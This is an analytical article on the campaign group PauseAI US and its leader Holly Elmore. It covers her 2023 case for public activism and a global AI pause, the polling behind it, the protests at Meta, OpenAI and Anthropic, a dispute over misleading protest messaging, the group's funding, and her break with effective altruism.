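# PauseAI US under Holly Elmore and its case that a pause is not a ban

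## 2023: the pause letter and Elmore's argument for public activism

PauseAI US is an American campaign group that wants governments to sign an international treaty pausing frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose AI models and the training of their successors. Holly Elmore founded and leads the group. In a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, she describes its work as teaching the public and elected officials about the risks of AI, organising local volunteers, and lobbying for a pause that lasts until there is representative oversight and development can go on safely. The group thinks it can be useful without winning the treaty. In an appeal to donors, PauseAI US (2024) said that most of its good effect would probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as respectable, so that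 milder safety measures become easier to pass.

The demand for a pause became widely known through an open letter. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no pause followed. Some critics thought the letter alarmist, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, thought it too weak and wanted an indefinite pause.

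Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). That organisation, PauseAI Global, now coordinates a network of national groups. PauseAI lists PauseAI US among them and says each runs its own campaigns.

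Elmore came to the issue from biology and animal welfare. *Holly Elmore on reducing rodent suffering*, a podcast interview from before the career change, describes Elmore as a Harvard PhD in evolutionary biology and former president of the university's effective altruism group. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it was an early source of people and money for AI safety. Elmore then studied wild animals at Rethink Priorities, an EA think tank. Its page *Holly Elmore* lists a paper on birth control for rodents as a less cruel alternative to poison. In a later forum comment, Elmore recalled that feeling conflicted about wild animal welfare as a cause made it easier to leave and organise for a moratorium on AI.

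Polling prompted Elmore to take up public campaigning. People in AI safety had long said that the public wouldn't understand and that politicians would think them crazy, so they avoided both. Then pollsters asked Americans about the pause letter and found majorities in favour. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore says she concluded that public campaigning was now the obvious next step, found that colleagues were less keen, and ended up doing it herself.

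### The case for the outside game

In September 2023 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a week-long AI Pause Debate. In her contribution, Elmore defended a global pause with no fixed length, starting as soon as possible, but she mostly discussed how to get one.

The argument starts from a diagnosis. Nearly everything that people in AI safety did was "inside game", which means seeking change from within institutions: technical research, jobs at AI companies, quiet attempts to reach positions of influence in government. Elmore thought this made sense while the subject lay outside the Overton window. After ChatGPT it no longer did, and the "outside game" of protest and public pressure stood almost empty. It was also cheap. Elmore later put the cost of each of her first two protests at about $2,000, without her own salary. (A reader pointed out that the protesters bear most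 of the cost, in time.)

Elmore also thought the inside game had drawbacks that insiders didn't notice. Strangers are baffled when someone calls a technology a threat to human survival and then takes a job helping to build it. They may decide that the warning is insincere, or a ploy to get rules written in the companies' favour. And people who depend on AI companies for salaries or access to models may come to see things as the companies do.

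Elmore argued that public pressure would give the insiders something to bargain with. Her example was ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which then needed companies' permission to test their new models for dangerous abilities. With enough voters watching, she wrote, companies might beg to be tested. She thought even clumsy regulation would help because it is slow. US federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental impact assessment, and she wanted a delay of a few years. One commenter found that figure worrying because, if licensing is slow enough, the first superintelligence will come from somebody who skipped the licence. Another replied that any serious licensing scheme would have to limit computing power tightly enough to prevent that. This is a fair answer, but such limits would require a much stronger state than environmental review does.

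The essay's most important comparison is with farm-animal campaigning. Several people had told Elmore they would rather build "a Humane League for AI", after the charity known for persuading companies to adopt welfare reforms, than hold protests. She answered that the Humane League does hold protests. It also works in a field where a more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a farm at night, take some animals and film the rest. A meat company that fears Direct Action Everywhere has a reason to sign a pledge with the Humane League. By analogy, a loud demand to stop frontier AI altogether should make licensing or compulsory testing look moderate.

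Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one, because the moderates looked less radical beside it. This fits Elmore's argument, but the researchers traced the effect to radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, and not to a radical agenda. PauseAI US has a demanding agenda and mild tactics, so the study gives little support to the claim that its demand alone will make other people's proposals look reasonable. The experiments also measured the sympathies of survey participants rather than the decisions of companies or legislatures.

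Elmore cites the abolition of slavery in the United States, votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol as changes that campaigners helped bring about, though she grants that cause and effect are hard to prove in such cases. Because all three campaigns succeeded and the list doesn't count those that failed, it shows that advocacy can work but is little evidence of how often it does. Elmore's fallback argument is that the stakes are so high, and so few people are doing this work, that even a modest chance of success is worth taking.

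### A simple demand and the burden of proof

Elmore favored asking for a pause because the demand is simple. Legislators write laws after bargaining, and she reasoned that each extra condition in a campaign's demand is one more thing that can go wrong along the way. "Align AI" takes too long to explain, and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that the industry would like. "Pause AI" is short, and if politicians garble it, the likely result is still some delay.

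A pause would also shift the burden of proof. At the time, Elmore wrote, critics had to prove that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could be dangerous. She wanted companies to have to prove that their products were safe. If people came to see *not* building AGI as normal, they would be less likely to feel that a halt was a loss.

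This drew the longest argument in the comments. One reader objected that societies have nearly always let inventors go ahead and imposed controls once harm appeared, as with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required proof of safety only since 1938. Others replied that builders and toymakers must now show that their products are safe, and that the firms making a system are best able to test it. Another reader argued that critics had already done their part by showing that AI could be dangerous in principle, and that each developer should now have to show that its own system is safe in practice.

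The objector found that reasonable but used it to argue against the pause. An FDA for AI would examine particular systems, while a general pause looks more like asking developers to prove that AI in the abstract can be safe. Elmore's essay doesn't make clear which standard she is proposing. She writes of labs proving that "their product is safe enough to develop", which is the first kind of proof, but she also calls for a halt to all frontier development, which fits the second better. A company could conceivably meet the first standard by itself, but it is hard to see how any single company could meet the second.

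### What the polls measured

Elmore's confidence rested on surveys, so their wording matters. YouGov asked about a pause twice in April 2023, and the second time it split its sample between three versions of the question to see whether the phrasing had swayed people. Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former employer, also asked about a pause that month, in deliberately more neutral language. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collected these and later polls, including one for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution.

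| Poll (US, 2023) | What people were asked to support | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll, 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a mention of 1,000 technology leaders and "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll, 1,000 adult citizens | The same wording | 61% | 19% |
| Same poll | The same, plus the critics' case | 60% | 20% |
| Same poll | Six-month pause, no arguments given | 57% | 22% |
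| Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | Pause on certain kinds of AI research, with a view from each side | 51% | 25% |
| AIPI and YouGov, in AI Impacts | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% |

Supporters outnumber opponents by roughly two to one or more in every row. Elmore also cited a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 76% of them thought AI could eventually threaten human existence and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it.

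But none of these questions describes Elmore's proposal. Most concern a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI, whereas she wants a worldwide halt of unknown length. AI Impacts concluded that most Americans backed a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI, and that fewer than 1% called AI the country's most important political issue. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and 48% expected it to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. Rethink Priorities warned that more extreme positions might have "little mass appeal". PauseAI US nonetheless says it speaks for "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". Only the first YouGov poll, which asked about a six-month pause, found support close to that number.

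A commenter on the essay raised the same doubt, pointing out that almost half of American adults tell pollsters they would ban factory farming, but nobody supposes they vote that way. A researcher who had repeated that poll replied that support fell to about 15% in the new version, but expected a smaller gap between what people say and what they really support on AI, where their own interests are at stake. Elmore replied that someone has to keep the public interested to maintain support, because industry will keep pushing against any safety law.

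More recent polling comes closer to Elmore's position. In a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines support for the first answer, which is close to Elmore's pause, with support for the second, which is a permanent ban.

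Another reader complained that the essay relied on American opinion, when Ipsos surveys show that Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI products. This is a serious problem for a policy that has to be global. Elmore answered that her campaign was aimed at the United States, which would lead on policy, and that questions about today's products differ from questions about future dangers. In Britain, 60% of respondents to a poll by YouGov and Control AI, another campaign group, endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). Neither Elmore's reply nor the British poll shows that people in China, whose government would have to sign the treaty, want a treaty.

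### Politicisation, hostility and violence

In the essay, Elmore describes a worst case in which Donald Trump says he wants to "Pause AI", the phrase becomes partisan overnight, and his opponents start to warm to the companies. She thought little could be done to prevent this beyond building a broad coalition, and that AI would become a partisan subject whether or not safety advocates took part. A commenter called this treatment cursory, arguing that politicians of both parties were then saying sensible things about AI and that protests might spoil it. The commenter asked whether Microsoft's executives would have signed that year's public statement on extinction risk if protesters had already been at the door. Elmore replied that politicisation is coming anyway. She may well be right, but that doesn't show that protest has no effect on its timing or severity.

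A second critic liked the essay but worried about tone. The critic argued that campaigns can work from outside without being hostile, and that Martin Luther King probably achieved more than Malcolm X. The critic cited a 2018 experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg in which violence by protesters made them seem unreasonable and so reduced support for them. The critic feared that even non-violent hostility might do the same to a young movement.

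Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they were always enough, but she wouldn't rule out hostility. She wrote that people think they hate the animal rights group PETA while moving towards its views and forgetting that they ever held others. She added that the AI companies were the ones behaving in a hostile and reckless way. Another commenter came away more worried. Elmore then clarified that advocacy must not cross the line into violence and that by "hostility" she had never meant violence.

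The wider movement faced public questions about that line in April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune reported that the suspect had been active on Pause AI's Discord server. Pause AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

### The first protests

Elmore's first protest brought 25 people to Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. They objected to Meta publishing its models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because anyone who has them can strip out the safety training. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) quotes Elmore's warning that a released model "cannot be recalled". On 21 October she led the San Francisco part of a seven-city protest to press the upcoming UK AI Safety Summit to stay focused on safety. *Tomorrow, the largest AI Safety protest ever* advertised the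 protest as the biggest yet.

The Meta protest was an early test of whether a simple message is hard to misread, and it went only moderately well. The announcement called Meta's current models "fundamentally unsafe", and some sympathetic readers objected that the real danger was later, more capable models. A draft also accused Meta of falsely calling its models open source, which sounded like a demand for more openness, although the protest opposed openness. Elmore conceded, "It is a confusing point, maybe too subtle for a protest," and cut it where she could.

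Reporters took far more interest in the Meta protest than in the summit protest. Elmore told The Inside View that she wasn't sure why, but suspected that a crowd outside a company's door makes a clearer story than a crowd in a park addressing governments abroad. She chose OpenAI as her next target partly for that reason.

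## 2024: the protests outside OpenAI

Some sources date PauseAI US to 2023 and others to 2024, because Elmore organised protests for months before she had a legal organisation. In July 2023 she posted a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects. She asked for $85,000 to cover six months of salary and expenses, and said she had already left her job and might "found an org in the next six months". The Meta protest and the October summit protest both took place in that period. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore recalls first working as an individual organiser, funded by private donations and a grant made to her personally. Manifund then became her fiscal sponsor, lending the project its charitable status so that foundations could give to it.

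PauseAI US registered as a California nonprofit corporation on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*. PauseAI dates the founding of the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global to 13 February 2024, although Meindertsma had been campaigning since the previous May. So the American group did not begin as a legal branch of the Dutch one.

### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, the rules for customers of its public services, prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI rewrote the page without announcing it. The new version still prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using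 ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) brought the change to public attention.

OpenAI gave two explanations. Spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted broad principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others", but declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it had not been clear whether such projects were allowed under the old term "military". The second explanation is more convincing, because "military and warfare" was already easy to read.

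Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as its product wasn't strictly a weapon. By October 2024 the company was seeking customers in the armed forces, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). In early 2026 it agreed to deploy its models on classified Pentagon networks, which led to a boycott and a picket at its headquarters, covered by Local News Matters (2026). OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) puts the number of people boycotting at more than 1.5 million.

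### The protest of 12 February

Elmore had planned a general protest against OpenAI before the policy change became news. As she explains in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she then made reversing the change the "small ask", a narrow, topical demand that gives reporters a reason to write a story. The "big ask" was still to pause AI.

The protest took place outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on a Monday evening, as employees were leaving work. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office, opposing military AI and AGI* puts the turnout at "dozens". The protesters wanted OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon, refuse all military clients and stop developing AGI, and they pleaded with its engineers to quit. The article includes no response from OpenAI. The company did not give up its Pentagon work.

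Elmore's argument connected the protest's two demands. She told VentureBeat that OpenAI's promises don't bind OpenAI. Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and in November it turned out that the board couldn't. Now the company had also rewritten its policy on military use. "Self governance is not enough for these companies," she said, and called for outside regulation. Her argument is stronger than the military theme alone would suggest, because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon.

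PauseAI US and No AGI, a group led by Sam Kirchner, organised the event. PauseAI's *About Us* lists it among the international movement's milestones, but in a November 2025 statement PauseAI US described it as mainly its own work. A forum post reproduces that statement beneath WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

No AGI opposed AGI outright. Kirchner told VentureBeat that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place" and preferred research on whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain in a computer. Kirchner's main worry was psychological, that people would lose the meaning they get from work if AGI did everything for them. Elmore, by contrast, asked for "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". VentureBeat also reported that Pause AI, unlike No AGI, would accept AGI if someone could develop it safely.

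The joint announcement, which invited people to a PauseAI protest, blurred that difference. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, it included Kirchner's "Psychological Threat" and said this threat applies even if AGI doesn't kill us. No proof of safety could answer that objection, so it is an argument for a permanent ban.

The two groups soon split over tactics. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law at protests, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune, and they went on to found Stop AI. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to stay non-violent and obey the law. It also checks protest signs, rejects any that could suggest violence, such as those with a picture of blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

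### Did the Pentagon message mislead people?

The protest also led to a public quarrel between Elmore and Mikhail Samin, who had attended it. In her press release, she had mistakenly written that OpenAI had changed its "charter", the document that sets out its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She corrected the error wherever she could find it and added a note saying so. Samin thought this missed the larger problem, and objected in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that the announcement told people OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client without specifying the work involved. The known work was open-source cybersecurity with DARPA, along with talks about preventing suicide among veterans.

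Samin proposed judging this kind of publicity by whether people become more willing to join the protest as they learn more about the facts. The publicity for this protest failed that test in at least one case, because a housemate of Samin's lost interest in going after hearing the details. Samin also reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came to the protest to oppose military uses of AI that might be helping Israel, and that they might have stayed away had they known what the work was. In late January, Samin had told Elmore that readers without the context could take her wording to mean help with offensive operations.

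Elmore denied any intent to mislead. She wrote that she hadn't expected people to assume the work involved weapons, and that she had probably thought about the subject for too long to see it as a newcomer would. One commenter, who took no position on her intentions, called the text significantly misleading. The commenter argued that people who think both sides are spinning the facts tend to do nothing, which helps whichever side already has more power. Elmore thanked the commenter and said she was chagrined at having miscommunicated.

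Samin was right on this point, but the other main objection is weaker. Samin argued that deleting two words removed no real barrier, because the usage policy covered only OpenAI's public services and the company could always have signed a separate contract with the Pentagon. But OpenAI's spokesperson had said the old wording left it unclear whether the DARPA work was allowed, so the company evidently saw the rule as an obstacle and removed it. Elmore's complaint that OpenAI revises its limits when they become inconvenient therefore holds, even though the impression that OpenAI was working on weapons was wrong. She had also asked how anyone could know that the next change wouldn't permit weapons. The 2026 agreement makes that a reasonable worry, but the 2024 announcement was still unclear to people who read it at the time.

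As with the Meta protest, the topical demand caused the confusion, not the demand to "Pause AI". Elmore had recommended a simple demand in 2023, but she kept adding a more complicated one at her protests because reporters need a news story.

Samin wanted the EA community to develop ways to stop individuals from taking potentially harmful actions on their own. Elmore refused any such oversight, writing that PauseAI US "is not an EA org" and does not need EA approval for what it does. Her remedy was to have her first employee check everything the group published. Until then, she had handled media work herself, with volunteers proofreading.

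### Thirteen countries in May, Anthropic in November

PauseAI Global coordinated the next large action, a set of protests in thirteen countries on 13 May 2024, a week before governments met in Seoul for the second international AI summit. The countries included the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that the protesters wanted governments to regulate AI companies and freeze the development of new cutting-edge models. In London they stood outside the government's science and technology department. WIRED also covered the protests.

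Protests were held in thirteen countries, but the one in San Francisco drew only about a dozen people. They gathered outside OpenAI in the morning with signs such as "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." The same day, OpenAI presented a new model that could take in sound and video and read a person's mood from their face. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* covered both events. OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment.

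Liron Shapira, speaking for PauseAI, told KQED that the group hoped the Seoul summit would establish that companies have no right to release ever more capable AI on their own authority. The group did not object to routine AI products. Meindertsma, in a statement for the international organisation, called for a treaty and said that the 22 people in the room were the only ones able to stop the race. The summit was a less promising target than the earlier one at Bletchley Park because fewer governments and companies planned to attend.

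The protest put into practice Elmore's hunch that protesting outside a company makes a better story. This time the San Francisco protesters brought a message for governments to OpenAI, and KQED could connect it to the company's product launch. That fits her explanation, though a single article can't separate the effect of the location from that of the launch.

PauseAI US planned its own protest for 22 November 2024 at the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic presents itself as concerned with safety, but Elmore saw no reason to exempt it. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said in a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Around the time of the planned protest, the group told donors it intended to protest every quarter and hand out flyers every month.

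### What a small protest can achieve

From the start, Elmore wanted demonstrations for the media attention they bring, and she never expected a few dozen people to make OpenAI stop. In her Manifund proposal, she hoped public pressure would help shift the burden of proof onto the companies.

She also thinks a protest conveys something that an article can't. When people hear that AI might kill everyone but see nobody in the streets, they reasonably conclude that nobody really believes it. Elmore calls this a "missing mood", and even a small crowd supplies some of that mood. In the interview with Shapira, she said that the San Francisco protests had been "big news items" despite their size, that other groups now hold protests too, and that the danger of AI has become a mainstream subject. "I think we seeded some stuff," she said.

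The news coverage is the easiest part to confirm. Bloomberg, ReadWrite and VentureBeat all covered the February protest, which is a lot of attention for an event of that size that presumably cost little. Still, "big news items" is a generous description of a newsletter item and two stories in the technology press. All three outlets mentioned the military in their headlines. Elmore had written that "Pause AI" is all most onlookers will ever know about the message, but someone who read only the headlines would have learned mainly that people objected to OpenAI working with the Pentagon. VentureBeat's article did include her full definition of a pause. KQED's referred to "a measured pause", which is an odd description of a worldwide halt with no end date.

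Turnout does not show that the movement was growing in San Francisco. After 25 people protested at Meta, dozens came to OpenAI in February and about a dozen in May. The May protest may have been smaller partly because it took place on a Monday morning, when most people are at work. The Pentagon issue may also have drawn people to the February protest who cared little about a pause.

Her claim to have seeded later protests is harder to assess. When people demonstrated against OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in March 2026, Futurism described the February 2024 protest as a forerunner. But the 2026 protesters were responding to a new and much larger agreement, and nothing shows that they needed the earlier example. Elmore's protests can't be credited with public support for a pause either, since pollsters found that support in April 2023, before she had held any. Elmore says new members still come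 to PauseAI because they have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which reached far more people than a street protest in San Francisco could.

The protests probably made the danger look a little more real to people who saw or read about them, at very little expense, though nobody has measured that effect. Elmore told Shapira that when she started PauseAI US, she expected direct protests against the industry to be a large part of its work, but that they have "become less of our focus".

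## 2024 to 2026: funding, the break with effective altruism and the move to Washington

PauseAI US nearly ran out of money in its first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants for work on threats to humanity's survival, had given it several early "speculation grants". Elmore expected more from the fund's main round but got nothing. In November 2024 she told donors that the group could last only until the end of the year, and asked for $150,000 to keep it going until mid-2025. Most of that would go on wages. The group's published budget put salaries at $260,000 a year, running costs at about $24,000 and events at no more than $15,000. Elmore said she had already given back a considerable part of her own salary.

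One donor gave $90,000, the value of one bitcoin, and urged other wealthy people to do the same because "There's no point being rich when the world ends." The group survived, and its 2024 tax return, reproduced by the nonprofit-data site Siviq, shows income of $288,319, spending of $249,095 and $113,534 in cash at the end of December. That cash would cover four or five months of spending at the planned rate. The return also lists Meindertsma, of PauseAI Global, as secretary of the American group's board.

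Like Elmore, organising director Felix De Simone came from EA. He had been a leader of the University of Chicago's EA group and had worked on state environmental campaigns. The third staff member, Lee Green, had just joined to run operations and came from strategy consulting.

De Simone had been lobbying in Washington since August and had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties, focusing on the relevant committees. He wrote that many offices had never heard the argument that people might lose control of AI. He described superintelligence to them as a "doomsday device" rather than a weapon, arguing that a country gains nothing by being first to build something that destroys everyone. He also presented the pause as "pro-safe innovation".

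One reader of the appeal trusted the group to run protests but wondered what it could add in Congress, where the Center for AI Safety and others were already lobbying. De Simone answered that those groups mostly wanted domestic regulation, while he was trying to persuade members that a treaty was possible. Elmore added that her group's lobbying was more of an outside game, because its authority came from grassroots support rather than prestige or spending. That was still mostly a plan, since one lobbyist talking to 16 offices is ordinary inside-game lobbying.

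### Did funders' investments shape the grants?

Some commenters suspected that financial interests explained SFF's decision. Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Elmore believed that he let other people choose the grants because of this conflict of interest, but that those people might favour the industry more than they realised. Another commenter disputed that motive, writing that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on SFF's grants, mostly for reasons unrelated to conflicts of interest.

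If that is right, Tallinn probably didn't block the grant himself. Elmore's subtler suggestion, that the people who choose the grants share the industry's outlook, could still be true, but nobody offered evidence for it. She also hadn't yet received the fund's feedback on her application. She later named SFF and the Future of Life Institute among her funders, so SFF was evidently willing to give some money to a group that campaigns against AI companies.

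Elmore makes a more serious charge against Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, which has since become Coefficient Giving. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that in 2023 it gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, and that it did so to serve Anthropic's interests. She told Shapira that Holden Karnofsky, its first chief executive, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. These ties would give any funder a conflict of interest. But Elmore doesn't say what the reasons were, so readers can't judge whether they were a pretext. A commenter on her post pointed out that a funder may turn an organisation down because it strongly opposes the work, or because the application fell just short.

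### "Wake up and quit"

The quarrel over money was part of a larger one about people from EA who take safety jobs at AI companies. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Elmore told them to "wake up and quit". She granted that a few safety-minded recruits might once have shaped a small company, and said that in 2016 she had favoured putting such people into OpenAI. But she argued that one more employee can't redirect a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and is much more likely to be changed by it. In a WXXI broadcast interview, *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), she compared these recruits to untrained spies and said that even the CIA loses trained ones to the other side.

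Elmore thinks safety staff also do harm by shielding the companies from criticism. In her view, their presence persuades others in EA that the companies are on their side. She also thinks people who work at the companies, hope to work there or have friends there avoid speaking plainly about the danger.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in EA, called her advice overstated and probably harmful. He argued that working at a company can give people expertise and a better platform, and that a safety paper from Google DeepMind influences public debate more than the same paper from outsiders. Another reader mentioned well-funded research and the chance to blow the whistle to governments. A third asked whether less careful people would fill the empty jobs. Elmore expected almost nothing to change inside the companies. She said the gain would come from a clearer and less impotent safety movement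 outside them.

That answer is consistent, but it means that an employee who resigns and stays silent would do little for Elmore's cause. Her claim about corruption has better support. In June 2025, in the thread *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she accused EA of having a "courage problem". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with it himself while he was there. He added that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think themselves immune.

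Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends working on AI differently. In a clip that WXXI played, he says that nobody can stop "the bus" but his company may help steer it. He argues that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would carry on, and if every American company stopped, China would win. Elmore replied that Chinese companies depend on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. She likened them to a water-skier who can never overtake the boat. If she is right, an American halt would slow China too, though it wouldn't necessarily stop companies that can also train models without distillation. She also accused Amodei of asking for regulation in public while Anthropic's lobbyists oppose it in private.

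### Carlsmith, LessWrong and "Holly's basilisk"

Elmore says her "call-out phase" began with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy who announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In an essay explaining the move, Carlsmith wrote that companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout". She told Shapira that he had set out every reason against taking the job and then taken it, and that she couldn't stand to see people congratulate him for it. By her own account, Carlsmith had weighed the objections and still thought he might do some good there. She regards that as an excuse because, in her view, admitting that something is wrong doesn't make it acceptable.

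She had already fallen out with the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with EA. When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities. Elmore expected members of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, to be just as enthusiastic, but thought they were more excited by critiques of the book than by the book itself. She took this as a sign that they cared more about their favourite subject than about saving the world, and says it was the betrayal that finally made her leave.

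According to Shapira, the LessWrong team answered that the site exists to surface new ideas, not to promote books, and that its readers already knew Yudkowsky's views. That policy is reasonable for a discussion site, but it doesn't fully answer Elmore's complaint, which was as much about the members' mood as about the site's policy. Still, lukewarm readers may have disagreed with how the book made its case, which wouldn't show that they had stopped caring about the danger.

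In June 2026 Elmore published *Holly's basilisk*. The title plays on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who failed to help build it. Elmore instead imagines a future in which an AI disaster kills some people but not everyone, the world agrees to a pause, and the public wants to know who was responsible. She predicts trials ("the Berkeley trials, perhaps") like those at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders for crimes against humanity. She says that offence did not exist when the Nazis acted. The accused would argue that somebody worse would have built the AI anyway, which she calls the Anthropic Defense and expects to sound feeble in front of the victims.

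Elmore wrote the post for the people who might stand trial. She thinks they fear missing out on a future shaped by superintelligence but assume a pause would not hurt them, and she wants them to consider prison and then leave. Shapira argued that campaigners should instead get a law passed and have those who break it afterwards punished. Elmore answered that prison would be just but that she was not proposing a particular law, and she ruled out vigilante justice. She said governments might in practice offer leniency in exchange for help making AI safe.

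Without such an offer, the threat could backfire, because anyone who expects a pause to lead to a trial has good reason to fight the pause. The threat also has little effect on people who think a pause will never happen.

The post also blames Anthropic for its part in a strike on a school in Iran in February 2026, which killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Elmore told Shapira that Claude had selected the target, a firmer claim than the evidence supports, but she also said that nobody may ever know exactly what happened. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings.

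### Does the anger lose allies?

In 2023 Elmore had agreed that friendly tactics should come first, but she later gave up on them with EA. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told EA Forum readers that they should all be ashamed of their complicity, and that she would write them off and turn to "the moral majority". One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier essays, replied that writing off people like that was a bad idea. Another donor also thought the post unfair.

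A survey quoted in the replies supports them. Of the EA Forum users who took part, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now and 21% wanted one if AI reached a particular threshold. Only 5% wanted to speed up. In the "courage problem" thread, Elmore had said her anger was really directed at influential people in San Francisco and Washington, who make the grants and work with the companies. Those people may well think differently from the average forum user, but in that case she was expressing her anger to the wrong people.

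A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. Elmore told a critic that "PauseAI doesn't need you", and another commenter pointed out that the critic had worked with De Simone on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress. One reader defended her, saying that a blunt tone attracts people who are tired of EA's manners. The critic guessed that donors had come to her through her earlier, more substantive essays. The $30,000 donor's account fits that guess, but one account isn't enough to confirm it.

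Shapira, a PauseAI US member who admires Elmore's willingness to say what others won't, distinguished criticising what people do from guessing at their motives. Elmore had taunted Dean Ball, a policy writer who had just joined OpenAI, by saying that Anthropic was his real first choice. Shapira objected that she couldn't know that. Elmore agreed that she speculates more than debaters should, but said that the industry depends on getting the benefit of the doubt. She also hopes that harsh words will make people examine themselves, whereas polite questions only draw out a rehearsed answer.

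This might work on some people, but Elmore applies it unevenly. She accused Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70%, of "regulatory capture" because he gushes about Anthropic's models. Shapira recalled Mowshowitz answering that the volume of criticism was too high for his role. Shapira then pointed out that he also praises Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and owns AI stocks, and asked why she had spared him. Elmore said that such investments were "playing with fire" and acknowledged that their long acquaintance might have biased her. She also conceded that she often writes with more anger than necessary and hasn't calculated the effect of everything she says online.

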